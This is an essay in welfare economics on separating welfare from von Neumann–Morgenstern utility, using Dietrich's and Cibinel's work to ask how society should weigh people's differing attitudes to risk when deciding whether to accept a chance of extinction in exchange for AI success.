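Abdellaoui and colleagues credit Peter Wakker with the idea that utility may apply outside risk once we separate it from probability weighting and loss aversion. Buchak also puts attitude to risk into the weights, but she thinks people can rationally weight probabilities differently. On both views, u might measure welfare, and 0.98 would be the wrong utility for the skeptic's status quo because it was calculated without her probability weights.

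If K is worth 0 and G is worth 100 to her, the gamble is worth 100 · r(1 − δ). She is indifferent at δ = 2%, so the welfare of the status quo must be 100 · r(0.98). The table shows what this does to a sum of welfare, if the enthusiast takes probabilities at face value and the sum does too:

| What a 98% chance of success counts as | Skeptic's welfare in Q | Cutoff for the sum of welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
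| 0.98 (no weighting) | 98 | 26% |
| 0.96 (r(p) = p²) | 96 | 27% |
| 0.90 | 90 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50% |

The last row is the first story, with attitude to risk in the weights instead of in φ. She has to treat a 2% chance of extinction as if it were 50%, which is more extreme than Buchak considers reasonable. Mogensen reports that Buchak thinks it is not unreasonable, but close to the limit, to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. The power curve r(p) = p^2.58 fits this description. Someone with that curve for whom the status quo is worth 50 would have a cutoff of about 24%.

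A power curve would need an exponent of about 34 to reach 2%. A 50% chance of any improvement would then get a weight of less than one in ten billion, so she would see almost no value in a coin flip between the status quo and AI success, even though she couldn't lose. A curve that drops sharply just below certainty would avoid this absurd result. It would describe someone who reacts strongly to any chance of extinction but cares little whether that chance is 2% or 5%.

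Loss aversion could also explain some of her caution. In Rotterdam, losses in the gambles counted about twice as much as equal gains. If the skeptic sees extinction as a loss from the status quo and counts it twice as much as an equal gain, her cutoff falls from 50% to 33%. Lowering it to 2% would take a factor of 49. So ordinary amounts of weighting and loss aversion leave much of her caution unexplained, and she probably also thinks the status quo is well above the midpoint.

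If the enthusiast also squares probabilities, accepting a 50% risk implies that the status quo is worth 25 to him, not 50. Correcting both people's utilities in this way raises the cutoff for the sum of welfare from 26% to 39%, and nearly all of the increase comes from correcting his.

### Asking people about extinction

Asking people what chance of extinction they would accept in return for AI success measures only their personal cutoffs. The survey must also make clear that the question isn't about how large the risk is, which some of Aaronson's readers missed. To separate the two stories, the survey would need a further question about strength of preference, such as how many times larger the loss from the status quo to extinction would be than the gain from the status quo to AI success. A skeptic who answers "49 times" is neutral to risk in welfare. One who answers "about the same" fits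 the first story, and "nine times" puts the status quo at 90.

We could also use a time trade-off. Suppose humanity will last another thousand years in the status quo and then die out. How many years of AI success, also followed by extinction, would be just as good? The skeptic should answer 500 in the first story and 980 in the second. This question involves no risk, but it has the same weakness as the medical version. Someone who cares little about the distant future might readily give up the last 500 years, even if she thinks life in the status quo is almost as good as life could be.

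The experiments give little reason to expect precise answers about AI catastrophe. They used probabilities between a quarter and three quarters and sums of up to a few thousand dollars. Farmers know what a change in prices means for them, and patients can report what an illness is like, but nobody has lived through AI success or can look back on extinction. We can check whether a person's answers are consistent and whether she repeats them a year later, but we have no experience against which to check their accuracy. She may also answer by imagining what risk she would take, in which case her stated strength of preference will match her vNM utility only because she worked it out from a gamble.

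## Inferring welfare from choices between gambles

Dietrich tries to infer people's welfare from the gambles they accept, instead of asking them how strong their preferences are. Observing more gambles isn't enough, because any welfare function w that ranks the outcomes correctly fits the same choices if we pick a suitable φ. So he adds three assumptions about welfare, and in *Welfare vs. Utility* (*Economic Theory*, September 2026) he proves that only one welfare function satisfies them all. This is meant to answer an old complaint that Sen and other critics of Harsanyi denied that vNM utility measures welfare but had no other measure that we could derive from choices.

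In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) also distinguish a person's marginal utility of money from an independent attitude to "pure risk", and argue that expected utility theory allows for both.

### A constant attitude to risk in welfare

Dietrich assumes that a person's attitude to risk in welfare is constant. This is weaker than assuming that people are neutral to risk in welfare, which would make vNM utility a measure of welfare. A constant attitude means that if every possible welfare level in a gamble rises by the same amount, the certain welfare that is just as good also rises by that amount. For example, if someone finds a coin flip between welfare levels of 1 and 2 as good as 1.4 for certain, she must find a flip between 2 and 3 as good as 2.4, and a flip between 101 and 102 as good as 101.4.

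This rules out anyone whose caution changes with their welfare. If φ(w) = √w, for example, a coin flip between 0 and 100 is as good as 25 for certain, but a flip between 100 and 200 is as good as about 146, not the 125 that constant caution would give. It also rules out the power function we used in the first story about the skeptic, because her aversion to risk grew as her welfare approached 100.

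Only straight lines and exponential curves remain. With a convenient zero and unit, they all have the form

φ(w) = (e^(ρw) − 1)/ρ

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is positive for someone who likes risk in welfare and negative for someone averse to it. To see why an exponential works, add 10 to every welfare level in a gamble. This multiplies every e^(ρw) by the same factor, e^(10ρ), and so multiplies their average by that factor as well. The certain welfare that matches the new average is therefore exactly 10 higher. Solving u = φ(w) for w gives

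w = ln(ρu + 1)/ρ

or simply w = u if ρ = 0. For the person who values the coin flip between 1 and 2 at 1.4, ρ is about −0.82.

The number inside the logarithm has to be positive, so ρ can't be negative if u has no upper limit, and can't be positive if u has no lower limit. The person whose vNM utility is √c has no upper limit on her utility, so she can't be averse to risk in welfare. Three of the four explanations we gave for her choices fail, because they need a φ that is neither a straight line nor an exponential. The fourth, that she is neutral to risk in welfare, remains possible, but so do new explanations in which she likes such risk, for example w = ln(√c + 1) with ρ = 1.

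Dietrich derives the assumption from two others. One is that a person judges a gamble by the changes it could make to her present welfare. The other is that her ranking of gambles doesn't depend on her present welfare. Suppose she finds a gamble exactly as good as some certain change in welfare. If we raise her starting welfare and every possible result by 10, the possible changes stay the same, so she still finds the gamble as good as that certain change, which now takes her to a welfare 10 higher. By the second assumption, she would also judge them equally good from any other starting point.

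He finds this plausible if a person's attitude to gaining and losing welfare is a deep character trait, since some people are cautious and others reckless whatever their situation. The experiments give mixed support. An exponential curve fitted the Dutch farmers' answers better than a straight line, but three of the six water experts switched between liking and disliking risk in welfare when the forecast changed. Nobody has tested whether people feel the same about losing a unit of welfare when they are comfortable and when they are close to losing everything, the comparison that matters most for extinction.

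### Letting welfare take any value

To find ρ, Dietrich assumes that a person's welfare can take any value, however high or low, which he calls "Full-range". The situations that produce extreme values needn't be realistic, and vNM utility can still be bounded.

Suppose that u has no lower limit and can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reach it. Welfare must then grow without limit as u approaches 2. Since ρ is negative here, w grows without limit only as ρu + 1 approaches zero. This must happen at u = 2, so ρ = −1/2. If ρ were −1/4, welfare could never rise above about 2.8, and if ρ were −1, the formula would break down at u = 1, although better outcomes are possible.

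The same reasoning gives ρ in three cases:

- If u has an upper limit B but no lower limit, ρ = −1/B.
- If u has a lower limit −A but no upper limit, ρ = 1/A.
- If u has no limit in either direction, ρ = 0.

The theorem doesn't cover people whose utility u is bounded both above and below. No value of ρ works for them, because the logarithm can become infinite at only one end.

It also does not cover the catastrophe gamble on its own. If K, Q and G are the only outcomes, the skeptic's utility runs only from 0 to 1. Both stories about her then fit a constant attitude to risk in welfare. She could be risk-neutral, with the status quo at 98, or have a ρ of about −0.078, with the status quo at 50. To decide between them, we would have to know how she ranks gambles over a much wider range of outcomes.

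Dietrich contrasts this with the Arrow–Pratt measure, which we can calculate from the bend in a utility curve around one level of consumption. To find ρ, we need the limits of the whole curve, so the most important evidence about a person's attitude to risk in welfare comes from gambles over outcomes more extreme than anyone has ever faced.

### A reference level of consumption

The remaining assumption, which Dietrich calls "Normalisation", sets the zero and unit of welfare. At some reference level of consumption, everyone's welfare is 0, and the same small increase in consumption adds the same amount of welfare for everyone. This is Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule, applied to w instead of u. To use the formula for w, we put u on the same scale, with a value of 0 and a slope of 1 at the reference level.

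The other two assumptions are enough to study one person. They fix her welfare function up to its zero and unit, so we can say which of two improvements is larger for her, or which outcome lies halfway between two others. We need the reference level to add her welfare to someone else's.

### Why people with different curvature get the same welfare

Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, describes the functions with a constant γ as the most widely used family for fitting utility to data. With a reference consumption of 1, they have the form

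u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ)

or ln c if γ = 1. For γ = 2, this is 1 − 1/c, which never reaches 1, so ρ = −1. Then ρu + 1 is 1/c, and

w = −ln(1/c) = ln c.

For γ = 0, utility is c − 1. It can't fall below −1, so ρ = 1. Then ρu + 1 is just c, and w is again ln c. In general, ρ = 1 − γ and every person in this family has a welfare of ln c:

| γ | u | Limit of u | ρ | w | Certain consumption as good as a coin flip between 1/4 and 4 |
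| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | c − 1 | above −1 | 1 | ln c | 2.13 |
| 1 | ln c | none | 0 | ln c | 1 |
| 2 | 1 − 1/c | below 1 | −1 | ln c | 0.47 |

The coin flip gives everyone an even chance of a welfare of −1.39 or 1.39, with an average of 0. The person with γ = 1 values it at exactly 0. The person with γ = 2 would accept a welfare of −0.75 to avoid the risk, and the person with γ = 0 would need at least 0.75 to give up the flip. So the person with γ = 0, whom economists call risk neutral because she ranks gambles by average consumption, likes risk in welfare as much as the person with γ = 2 dislikes it. Dietrich observes that economists who disagree about γ can therefore agree about welfare and disagree only about how people choose under risk.

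The reason for using a logarithm is that it makes a constant γ equivalent to a constant attitude to risk in welfare. A person with a constant γ makes the same choices if we double every amount of consumption in the gambles. A person with a constant attitude to risk in welfare makes the same choices if we add a fixed amount to every level of welfare. If welfare is ln c, doubling consumption always adds the same amount, ln 2, to welfare.

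We can apply the result to Ann and Bob, whose vNM utilities were c and 10√c. With a reference level of 25 units, each has a welfare of 25 · ln(c/25). The best division of 100 units is now 50 each, instead of 75 for Ann and 25 for Bob, and the best division of 1,000 is 500 each. Bob's attitude to risk no longer reduces his share. Moving the reference level doesn't change these answers, because it rescales both people's welfare in the same way, whereas the choice of poverty line determined Bob's share when we summed vNM utilities.

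Some evidence that doesn't involve gambles also suggests that welfare is logarithmic in income. Ernst Heinrich Weber found that the smallest increase people notice in a stimulus is a roughly constant fraction of its starting intensity. Gustav Fechner relied on this finding when he proposed, in the nineteenth century, the law that the felt size of a stimulus rises with the logarithm of its intensity (Sinn 1985). If income works like a stimulus, and every barely noticeable improvement adds the same welfare, then welfare rises with the logarithm of income.

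The French students' direct judgments of strength of preference fit this too. The students named sums of money that were meant to be equal steps apart in strength of preference. If we assume each student had about 15,500 francs (some $2,600) of other money, every step raised the total by 13% to 15%, so the steps are almost equal on a logarithmic scale. But we chose the 15,500 to get a good fit, and other curves might fit as well.

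### Extending the formula to death

Death isn't a level of consumption, so the theorem doesn't assign it a welfare level. We can still put a person's utility for death into the formula, but Dietrich doesn't do this, and the calculation goes beyond what he proves.

As in Jones's model, suppose everyone values a year of life at six years of today's consumption. If today's consumption is the reference level, death then has a utility of −6 for everyone. Suppose also that AI success multiplies consumption by 55, which gives everyone a welfare of ln 55, or about 4.0:

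| γ | Welfare of death | Equally bad level of consumption, as a share of today's | Personal cutoff | Cutoff for expected welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | none | 90% | none |
| 1 | −6 | 1/403 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | −1.95 | 1/7 | 14% | 67% |
| 3 | −1.28 | 1/3.6 | 7.7% | 76% |

For γ = 0, we would need the logarithm of −5, which doesn't exist. Consuming nothing has a utility of −1 for this person, so death, at −6, is far worse than any level of consumption. The formula already assigns every possible welfare, down to minus infinity, to some positive level of consumption, so no number is left for an outcome worse than all of them. The same problem arises for anyone whose γ is 5/6 or less.

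The last column shows the highest risk at which the gamble raises a person's expected welfare. This risk is higher for more cautious people, which is also strange. Someone with γ = 3 would refuse any risk above 7.7%, yet the gamble would raise her expected welfare even at a risk of 70%. All four people have the same utility for death, and the method gives them the same welfare from consumption. It therefore attributes part of the more cautious person's utility for death to a dislike of risk, and counts death itself as less bad for her. According to the table, death is about as bad for her as losing 72% of her income, which is hard to believe.

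Dietrich wouldn't necessarily recommend these high cutoffs, because he proposes that society adopt people's average attitude to risk in welfare instead of being neutral. But his welfare numbers would be the same. For someone with γ = 2, the status quo is a third of the way from death to AI success in welfare, but 86% of the way in vNM utility. She resembles the skeptic in the first story, who stands to gain a lot from AI success but hates to gamble. Jones's explanation of the same person's low cutoff fits the second story instead.

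Including outcomes worse than death gives death a defined welfare, but it makes the benefit of AI success to the person with γ = 0 depend on how terrible the worst imaginable life would be. Suppose extreme suffering lowers her minimum possible utility from −1 to −12, so that ρ is 1/12. Death then has a welfare of −8.3. However, the welfare gain from multiplying her consumption by 55 rises from 4.0 to 20.5, even though she ranks gambles over consumption exactly as before.

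### Are people alike at the reference level?

Dietrich calls his choice of zero and unit "far from innocent" when we compare people. For one person, 0 and 1 can stand for whatever her welfare happens to be at the reference level. But comparing several people requires the numbers to mean the same thing for each of them, so the choice implies that everyone is equally well off at that level and benefits equally from a small improvement. An observer who knows only people's choices can't check this, or even tell what condition 0 represents.

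He offers two defences. The first is that people are alike in misery. Whether you prefer Bach or Beethoven may affect your welfare once your basic needs are met, but hunger is bad for everyone in much the same way. This defence works best if the reference level is extreme poverty and if we describe people's situations in detail, including their health and not just their income. It is a poor defence of using today's average consumption as the reference level, as we did in the calculation about death.

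The other defence is that we should treat people as alike for the sake of equality, whether or not they are. Fleurbaey and Zuber's argument about transfers across the poverty line also works for welfare, provided that everyone's welfare flattens as consumption rises. But the numbers then no longer measure how well off people actually are, and the reason for wanting to replace vNM utility was to measure that.

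With a constant γ, assuming that people are alike at one level makes them alike at every level. If two people have the same consumption and the same γ, the method gives both a welfare of ln c, even if one is healthy and the other is in constant pain. If we knew how their welfare differs at the reference level, we could use a different zero and unit for each, as Dietrich recommends where possible. That information would have to come from something other than their choices between gambles.

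### How much the full-range assumption decides

The assumption that welfare can take any value is partly a choice of how to number welfare levels. We could replace every welfare level w with e^w, which is always positive and ranks the outcomes in the same order. Dietrich proves a more general theorem that covers such alternatives. For each choice of range, a matching version of the constant-attitude assumption again leaves exactly one welfare function.

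Suppose welfare is always positive, and a person's attitude to risk is constant for proportional changes in welfare, rather than for changes by a fixed amount. If welfare and marginal welfare are both 1 at the reference level, everyone with a constant γ then has w = c. An extra pound now adds as much to a rich person's welfare as to a poor person's, so all divisions of money between Ann and Bob are equally good. People make the same choices as before, so whether their welfare is ln c or c depends entirely on the assumptions we add.

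Dietrich prefers the original assumptions because he thinks they fit comparisons of welfare differences. If a gain of one unit is the same gain wherever it starts, a person with a stable character should feel the same about risking it at any level of welfare. To address the range of welfare, he imagines a staircase of situations, each better than the last by the same amount. If the steps never run out, welfare has no upper limit. Likewise, an endless staircase going down would show that it has no lower limit. He presents his preference as a conjecture, which he supports with an informal argument but does not prove.

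The staircase works only if we can always find another improvement of the same size. People who think that money can make a life only so good will deny that we can, at least if the situations are levels of consumption. On their view, someone with γ = 2 might be neutral to risk in welfare and have a welfare of 1 − 1/c, which approaches 1 but never reaches it as consumption c rises. This view satisfies the constant-attitude assumption and is Jones's explanation for refusing a large risk of extinction. Only the full-range assumption excludes this view, and no choice between gambles could show that the view is false.

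Even if welfare has no limit, we may not be able to tell whether vNM utility has one. Suppose one person's utility is ln c at all levels of consumption. Another's is also ln c up to a thousand times today's consumption, but then flattens as it would with γ = 2 and never exceeds about 7.9. They make the same choices in every gamble that pays less than a thousand times today's consumption. Yet ρ is 0 for the first person and −0.13 for the second, and a 55-fold increase in consumption adds 4.0 to the first person's welfare and 5.6 to the second's. (Smoothing the join, as the theorem strictly requires, would hardly change these figures.) In practice, Dietrich suggests fitting a standard utility function to a person's choices and applying the theorem to that function. Any upper limit then comes from the function the economist picked, because the person's choices don't involve consumption that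 high.

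## Whether society should count people's attitudes to risk

Suppose we could measure the skeptic's welfare and found that the first story about her is true. Her welfare is 0 in a catastrophe, 50 under the status quo and 100 if AI succeeds, the same as the enthusiast's. She refuses any risk above 2% only because she is averse to risk in welfare. Should society be more cautious because of her? From here on we give her the exponential φ, because one of the answers below requires a constant attitude to risk.

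If a person's attitude to risk counts, the reason can't be that it changes how well off she is. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, imagines that you care only about how well a certain person is doing, and you know that she is in pain. She is either in less pain and averse to risk, or in more pain and fond of it. You should hope that she is in less pain, whatever her attitude to risk. But if we measured her welfare by her vNM utility, a strong enough liking for risk could make up for the extra pain.

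### Adding up welfare

A classical utilitarian would add up people's welfare and have society be risk-neutral about the total. For the enthusiast and the skeptic, this gives a social cutoff of 50%.

The problem with this answer is clearer if we replace the enthusiast with a second skeptic. The welfare totals don't change, so by this answer society should still accept any risk up to 50%, but both people refuse any risk above 2%. Society would be risking their lives against their wishes, even though they are the only people the gamble is meant to benefit.

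Sometimes we should ignore a unanimous preference because people have false beliefs or don't know what is good for them. Cibinel sets these cases aside by assuming that everyone has the same evidence, prefers more welfare to less, and has coherent and reasonable attitudes to risk. He finds it very hard to deny that society should follow a unanimous preference under these conditions.

A utilitarian could reply that the skeptic's attitude is unreasonable, since she would rather have a welfare of 9 for certain than a coin flip between 0 and 100. Cibinel allows that we might rule out extreme attitudes, but milder ones lead to the same conflict. If both people had a φ of √w, each would have a cutoff of 29%, and society would still accept risks of up to 50% on their behalf.

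A better defence is that respecting unanimous preferences can lead to results that we know will be worse. In one example, the two skeptics live on separate planets and are offered a choice between a welfare of 10 each and a coin flip that decides which of them gets 100 and which gets 0. Both prefer the certain 10, but the coin flip produces a total of 100 instead of 20 however it lands. Someone who ranks outcomes by total welfare but respects unanimous preferences would have to choose the option that is sure to turn out worse.

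Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, derive expected utility for society from principles that forbid such choices. These include the requirement that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens. The derivation doesn't use people's own preferences between gambles. However, their result for a fixed population also allows society to add up a curved function of welfare, so we need a further argument to show that society should be neutral to risk in welfare.

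Cibinel draws the opposite lesson from a similar example. One medicine would fully cure one of two patients, chosen by a coin flip, and leave the other ill, giving them welfare of 10 and 0. Another would half cure both, giving each a welfare of 5. Two patients who like risk both want the first medicine, and two who are averse to it both want the second. It shouldn't matter which patient the first medicine cures, so its result is equally good however the coin lands. If we respect the patients' wishes, 10 and 0 must therefore be a better result than 5 and 5 for the risk-loving pair and a worse one for the risk-averse pair.

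Because the welfare numbers are the same for both pairs, this is a problem for anyone who ranks outcomes by welfare alone, whether or not they add it up. Cibinel concludes that we have to choose between ranking outcomes this way and respecting unanimous preferences.

### Adding up vNM utilities

Another answer is to keep summing vNM utilities while admitting that the sum doesn't measure total welfare. The social cutoff is then 2% for two skeptics, whatever the scale, and 26% for the enthusiast and the skeptic on the scale with K = 0 and G = 1.

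The view that Cibinel calls the Risk-Priority View applies a function to each person's welfare that represents that person's attitude to risk, then adds up the results. According to Dietrich, Cibinel has since defended a version of it. Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a principle about risk-taking to argue for giving priority to the worse off. Ordinary prioritarianism, however, applies the same function to everyone's welfare, whatever their attitude to risk.

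The case for the view begins with two axioms, Strong Pareto and Interprofile Anonymity. The first is the principle about unanimous preferences that Harsanyi's theorem relies on, and the second prevents society from favouring particular people. Suppose Cam is averse to risk in welfare, Dale likes it and Elise is neutral. All three start with the same welfare, and a policy would certainly make Dale better off and Cam worse off, without affecting Elise. Society judges that Dale's gain outweighs Cam's loss. Now suppose Cam and Dale swap attitudes to risk, and the policy benefits Cam at Dale's expense. The person who likes risk gains exactly as much as before and the person who is averse to it loses exactly as much, so society must again approve. Elise's attitude makes no difference because the policy doesn't affect her.

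Harsanyi's theorem allows society to give different weights to two people with the same attitude to risk. Interprofile Anonymity rules this out. Together with Strong Pareto and the vNM axioms, it implies that everyone with the same attitude to risk must have their utility on the same scale. A weaker condition that permits Allais's choices can replace the full independence axiom, because the two principles about fairness then exclude those choices.

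But how should the scale for one attitude to risk compare with the scale for another? Since we are assuming that we already know whose welfare changes more, the answer depends on how much the same gain in welfare matters morally when it goes to people with different attitudes.

One proposal, meant mainly to show that a sensible scale exists, uses two levels of welfare, one at which a person is moderately badly off and one at which a person is moderately well off. It scales people's utilities so that an extra unit of welfare has the same value for risk-averse and risk-neutral people at the lower level, and for risk-loving and risk-neutral people at the higher level. Risk-averse people then have priority below the lower level, risk-neutral people between the two, and risk-loving people above the higher level. The idea is that risk-averse people care most about avoiding bad lives and risk-loving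 people care most about having excellent ones, so society should give each group more of what it cares about.

We can apply this to the catastrophe gamble. Only the lower level matters, because neither the enthusiast nor the skeptic likes risk in welfare:

| Welfare of someone moderately badly off | Skeptic's weight divided by the enthusiast's | Social cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.28 | 40% |
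| 25 | 0.90 | 27% |
| 40 | 2.9 | 14% |

Even when we know everyone's welfare and attitude to risk, the social cutoff depends heavily on a moral judgement about how low welfare must be for a life to count as bad.

### Why equal welfare counts unequally

The obvious objection is that attitudes to risk then affect choices that involve no risk. The Risk-Priority View violates Outcome Anonymity, the requirement to be impartial about who has which level of welfare. In one of Cibinel's examples, we can benefit either a risk-neutral person or a risk-averse person, both of whom start at 0. On this view, a benefit of 10 units should go to the risk-neutral person and a benefit of 2 units should go to the risk-averse person. If the benefit is 5 units, it doesn't matter who gets it.

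Larger violations are possible. On the scale with K = 0 and G = 1, society should raise the skeptic's welfare from 0 to 50 rather than the enthusiast's from 0 to 90, even though the enthusiast would gain almost twice as much.

Cibinel considers whether a Unanimity Rule could respect unanimous preferences without this consequence. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another only if everyone likes it at least as much. The rule does not rank the catastrophe gamble against the status quo when the risk is between 2% and 50%, because the enthusiast and the skeptic disagree. It also ranks outcomes by whether people wanted the choice that led to them. If the risk is 1%, both people want to gamble, so the rule ranks every result of the gamble, including extinction, above the status quo.

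Suppose we respect unanimous preferences, link our evaluation of options to our evaluation of their outcomes, and accept that reasonable people can differ about risk. Cibinel proves that we must then accept one of two bad consequences: either we count equal welfare unequally in choices without risk, or we sometimes rank one outcome above another even though everyone is equally well off in both. The second can lead us to prefer outcomes that are worse for everyone, as the Unanimity Rule does.

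So defenders of the Risk-Priority View have to justify the unequal treatment. One argument is that everyone could agree to it in advance. Suppose Alda likes risk in welfare and Bruno is averse to it. There is an even chance that both will end up at welfare level 20, with enough resources to raise one of them to 30, or that both will end up at 70, with enough to raise one to 80. If we toss a coin to decide whom to help, each has a 25% chance of ending up at each of 20, 30, 70 and 80. If we instead help Bruno when they are badly off and Alda when they are well off, Alda has an even chance of 20 or 80, and Bruno has an even chance of 30 or 70.

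Both have an expected welfare of 50 under either policy. Alda prefers the second policy because it is riskier for her, and Bruno prefers it because it is safer for him. If the bad situation occurs and we help Bruno, we can tell Alda that this was part of a plan she preferred.

But the argument depends on the odds. If the bad situation has a probability of 90%, the plan lowers Alda's expected welfare from 30 to 26 and raises Bruno's from 30 to 34. Alda will object unless she likes risk a great deal. Under the Risk-Priority View, we should still help Bruno in the bad situation, however likely that situation was.

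A second argument appeals to responsibility. In one example, a storm's lightning has a 50% chance of striking anyone who stays at home and a 75% chance of striking anyone who goes surfing. Alda surfs, Bruno stays at home, and lightning strikes both. If we can treat only one of them, it seems right to treat Bruno, because Alda chose to take more risk. This seems right even if we learn that lightning would have struck Alda at home.

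Defenders extend this argument to people who never took the particular risk that hurt them. They treat a person's general attitude to risk as a choice, made in the knowledge that life may go badly. On this view, someone who chose to be bold has a weaker claim to help, even after an accident she could not have prevented. This is less convincing than the storm example, because people decide whether to go surfing but may have little control over how they feel about risk. If attitude to risk is a deep character trait, as Dietrich suggests, it is less plausible that people are responsible for it.

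### Giving society the average attitude

We can evaluate the catastrophe gamble while counting equal welfare equally. In each of its three outcomes, the enthusiast and the skeptic are equally well off. Society could rank these outcomes by total welfare and still refuse a large risk because it is averse to risk in total welfare.

Dietrich develops this idea into what he calls risk-impartial utilitarianism. Outcomes that are certain are ranked by total welfare, as in classical utilitarianism. For gambles, society adopts the average of people's attitudes to risk in welfare. If ρ̄ is the average of people's ρ, which is negative for anyone averse to such risk, and W is total welfare, society maximizes the expected value of

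(e^(ρ̄W) − 1)/ρ̄

or of W itself if ρ̄ is zero. Dietrich thinks that neutrality may be the most utilitarian attitude, since it adds up welfare across possible outcomes just as utilitarians add it up across people. But he finds it questionable to impose neutrality on a society whose members are all averse to risk.

In our example, the enthusiast's ρ is 0 and the skeptic's is about −0.078, so society's is −0.039. Society is half as risk-averse as the skeptic, but the totals of 0, 100 and 200 are twice her own welfare levels, so the two effects cancel and the social cutoff is exactly 2%. Dietrich doesn't apply his rule to extinction, so this calculation and the following ones are ours.

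The same thing happens in larger groups. Adding people lowers each person's share in the average attitude but increases the total at stake in the same proportion. If everyone's welfare is 0, 50 and 100, the odds for the social cutoff are therefore the product of the odds for the personal cutoffs. A skeptic's 2% cutoff is odds of 1 to 49, and an enthusiast's 50% cutoff is odds of 1 to 1, so adding an enthusiast doesn't change the product. Two skeptics together have odds of 1 to 2,401, or a cutoff of about 0.04%.

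The table compares this with the other two answers. The last column shows what would happen if we changed Dietrich's rule and applied the average attitude to average welfare instead of total welfare:

| Group | Sum of welfare | Sum of vNM utilities (K = 0, G = 1) | Average attitude, total welfare | Average attitude, average welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One enthusiast, one skeptic | 50% | 26% | 2% | 12.5% |
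| Two skeptics | 50% | 2% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 99 enthusiasts, one skeptic | 50% | 49.5% | 2% | 49% |
| Ten people with a cutoff of 40% | 50% | 40% | 1.7% | 40% |

The results in the third column are hard to accept. One skeptic outweighs 99 enthusiasts, and when ten people would each accept a 40% risk, society refuses anything above 1.7%. Two skeptics would both take a 1% risk, but society refuses it. Like the sum of welfare, this rule conflicts with unanimous preferences, but by being too cautious rather than too bold. In a population of billions with even a slight average aversion to risk in welfare, the highest risk society would accept would be practically zero.

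Using average welfare removes the problem for the catastrophe gamble, because the social cutoff then always lies between the lowest and highest personal cutoffs, but it doesn't remove the problem in general. Suppose the two skeptics on separate planets face a choice between 45 each and the coin flip that gives one of them 100 and the other 0. Both prefer 45 by a wide margin. But average welfare is 50 whichever way the coin lands, so society would choose the coin flip under either version of the rule.

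Risk-impartial utilitarianism thus respects unanimity about outcomes that are certain, but not about gambles. If everyone is sure to be better off with one option than with another, so is society. Dietrich shows that the rule keeps society's preferences in line with the vNM axioms and gives society a constant attitude to risk equal to the average of its members' attitudes. He doesn't claim that the rule satisfies the Pareto principle.

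He also describes a rule with the opposite strengths, which he calls ex-ante utilitarianism. It takes the certain welfare that each person considers exactly as good as the gamble and adds up these amounts, so the skeptic's attitude to risk affects only her own amount. The rule gives a cutoff of about 20% for the enthusiast and the skeptic and 2% for two skeptics, and it always respects unanimous preferences. But society's preferences no longer satisfy the vNM axioms. In the earlier choice between 10 each and the coin flip, society would choose 10 each, for a total of 20, even though it ranks both results of the coin flip higher.

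Dietrich finds it hard to choose between respecting unanimous preferences and keeping society's preferences coherent. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, look for a compromise. They start with a fair ranking of situations without risk, then extend it to gambles in a way that accounts for people's attitudes to risk and keeps society's preferences coherent. One application is catastrophic risk from climate change.

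### A risk that nobody can opt out of

With many risks, each person can follow their own attitude. If the enthusiast and the skeptic had the same illness, he could accept a dangerous operation and she could refuse it. The same would be true of the catastrophe gamble if they lived on separate planets. At a 10% risk, he would gamble and she would not, and their vNM utilities would total 0.90 + 0.98 = 1.88 on the scale with K = 0 and G = 1.

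On a single planet, they must either both gamble, for a total of 1.80, or both keep the status quo, for a total of 1.48. If they gamble, the skeptic faces a risk five times as large as the most she would accept, and if they don't, the enthusiast loses a prospect he values far more than the status quo. Whoever decides imposes one person's attitude to risk on the other, or an attitude that neither of them has.

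Respect for autonomy doesn't settle which to do. Cibinel takes it to mean that society should defer to people's attitudes when their own welfare is at stake, which he notes is only loosely connected to not interfering with them. His principle applies only when everyone agrees, so it doesn't cover risks between 2% and 50%, where the enthusiast and the skeptic disagree.

A stronger principle would give everyone the right to refuse a serious risk of death. The social cutoff would then be the lowest personal cutoff. Among billions of people, somebody will refuse any risk at all, so the principle would in effect ban the gamble. It would also let the skeptic block the gamble without letting the enthusiast demand it. That asymmetry may be reasonable if killing someone is morally worse than failing to improve their life, but this reason would apply just as much if the skeptic were neutral to risk.

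Extinction also weakens the arguments for the Risk-Priority View. Alda could accept a plan that favoured Bruno in bad times because it favoured her in good times. But the skeptic can't count on safer treatment in later decisions to make up for the catastrophe gamble, because there may be no later decisions. The argument from responsibility has a similar problem. After an ordinary disaster, we could give priority to people who had opposed the risk, but extinction would leave nobody to help. Any weight that the skeptic's refusal deserves must therefore be given when the decision is made.

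Cibinel counts only people's preferences about their own welfare, but the skeptic's refusal may also reflect her moral views. Suppose she would accept a 20% risk of her own death for the benefits of AI success, but only a 2% risk that everyone dies. Then the 20% reflects her attitude to risk in her own life, and the rest of her caution comes from a moral view about extinction. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to defer to her about her own life, but it gives her no special authority over other people's lives. The same applies to the enthusiast if he would risk everyone's life for the sake of future generations. Their views about extinction may be correct, but society would have to judge the arguments for them rather than average them as if they were attitudes to risk.
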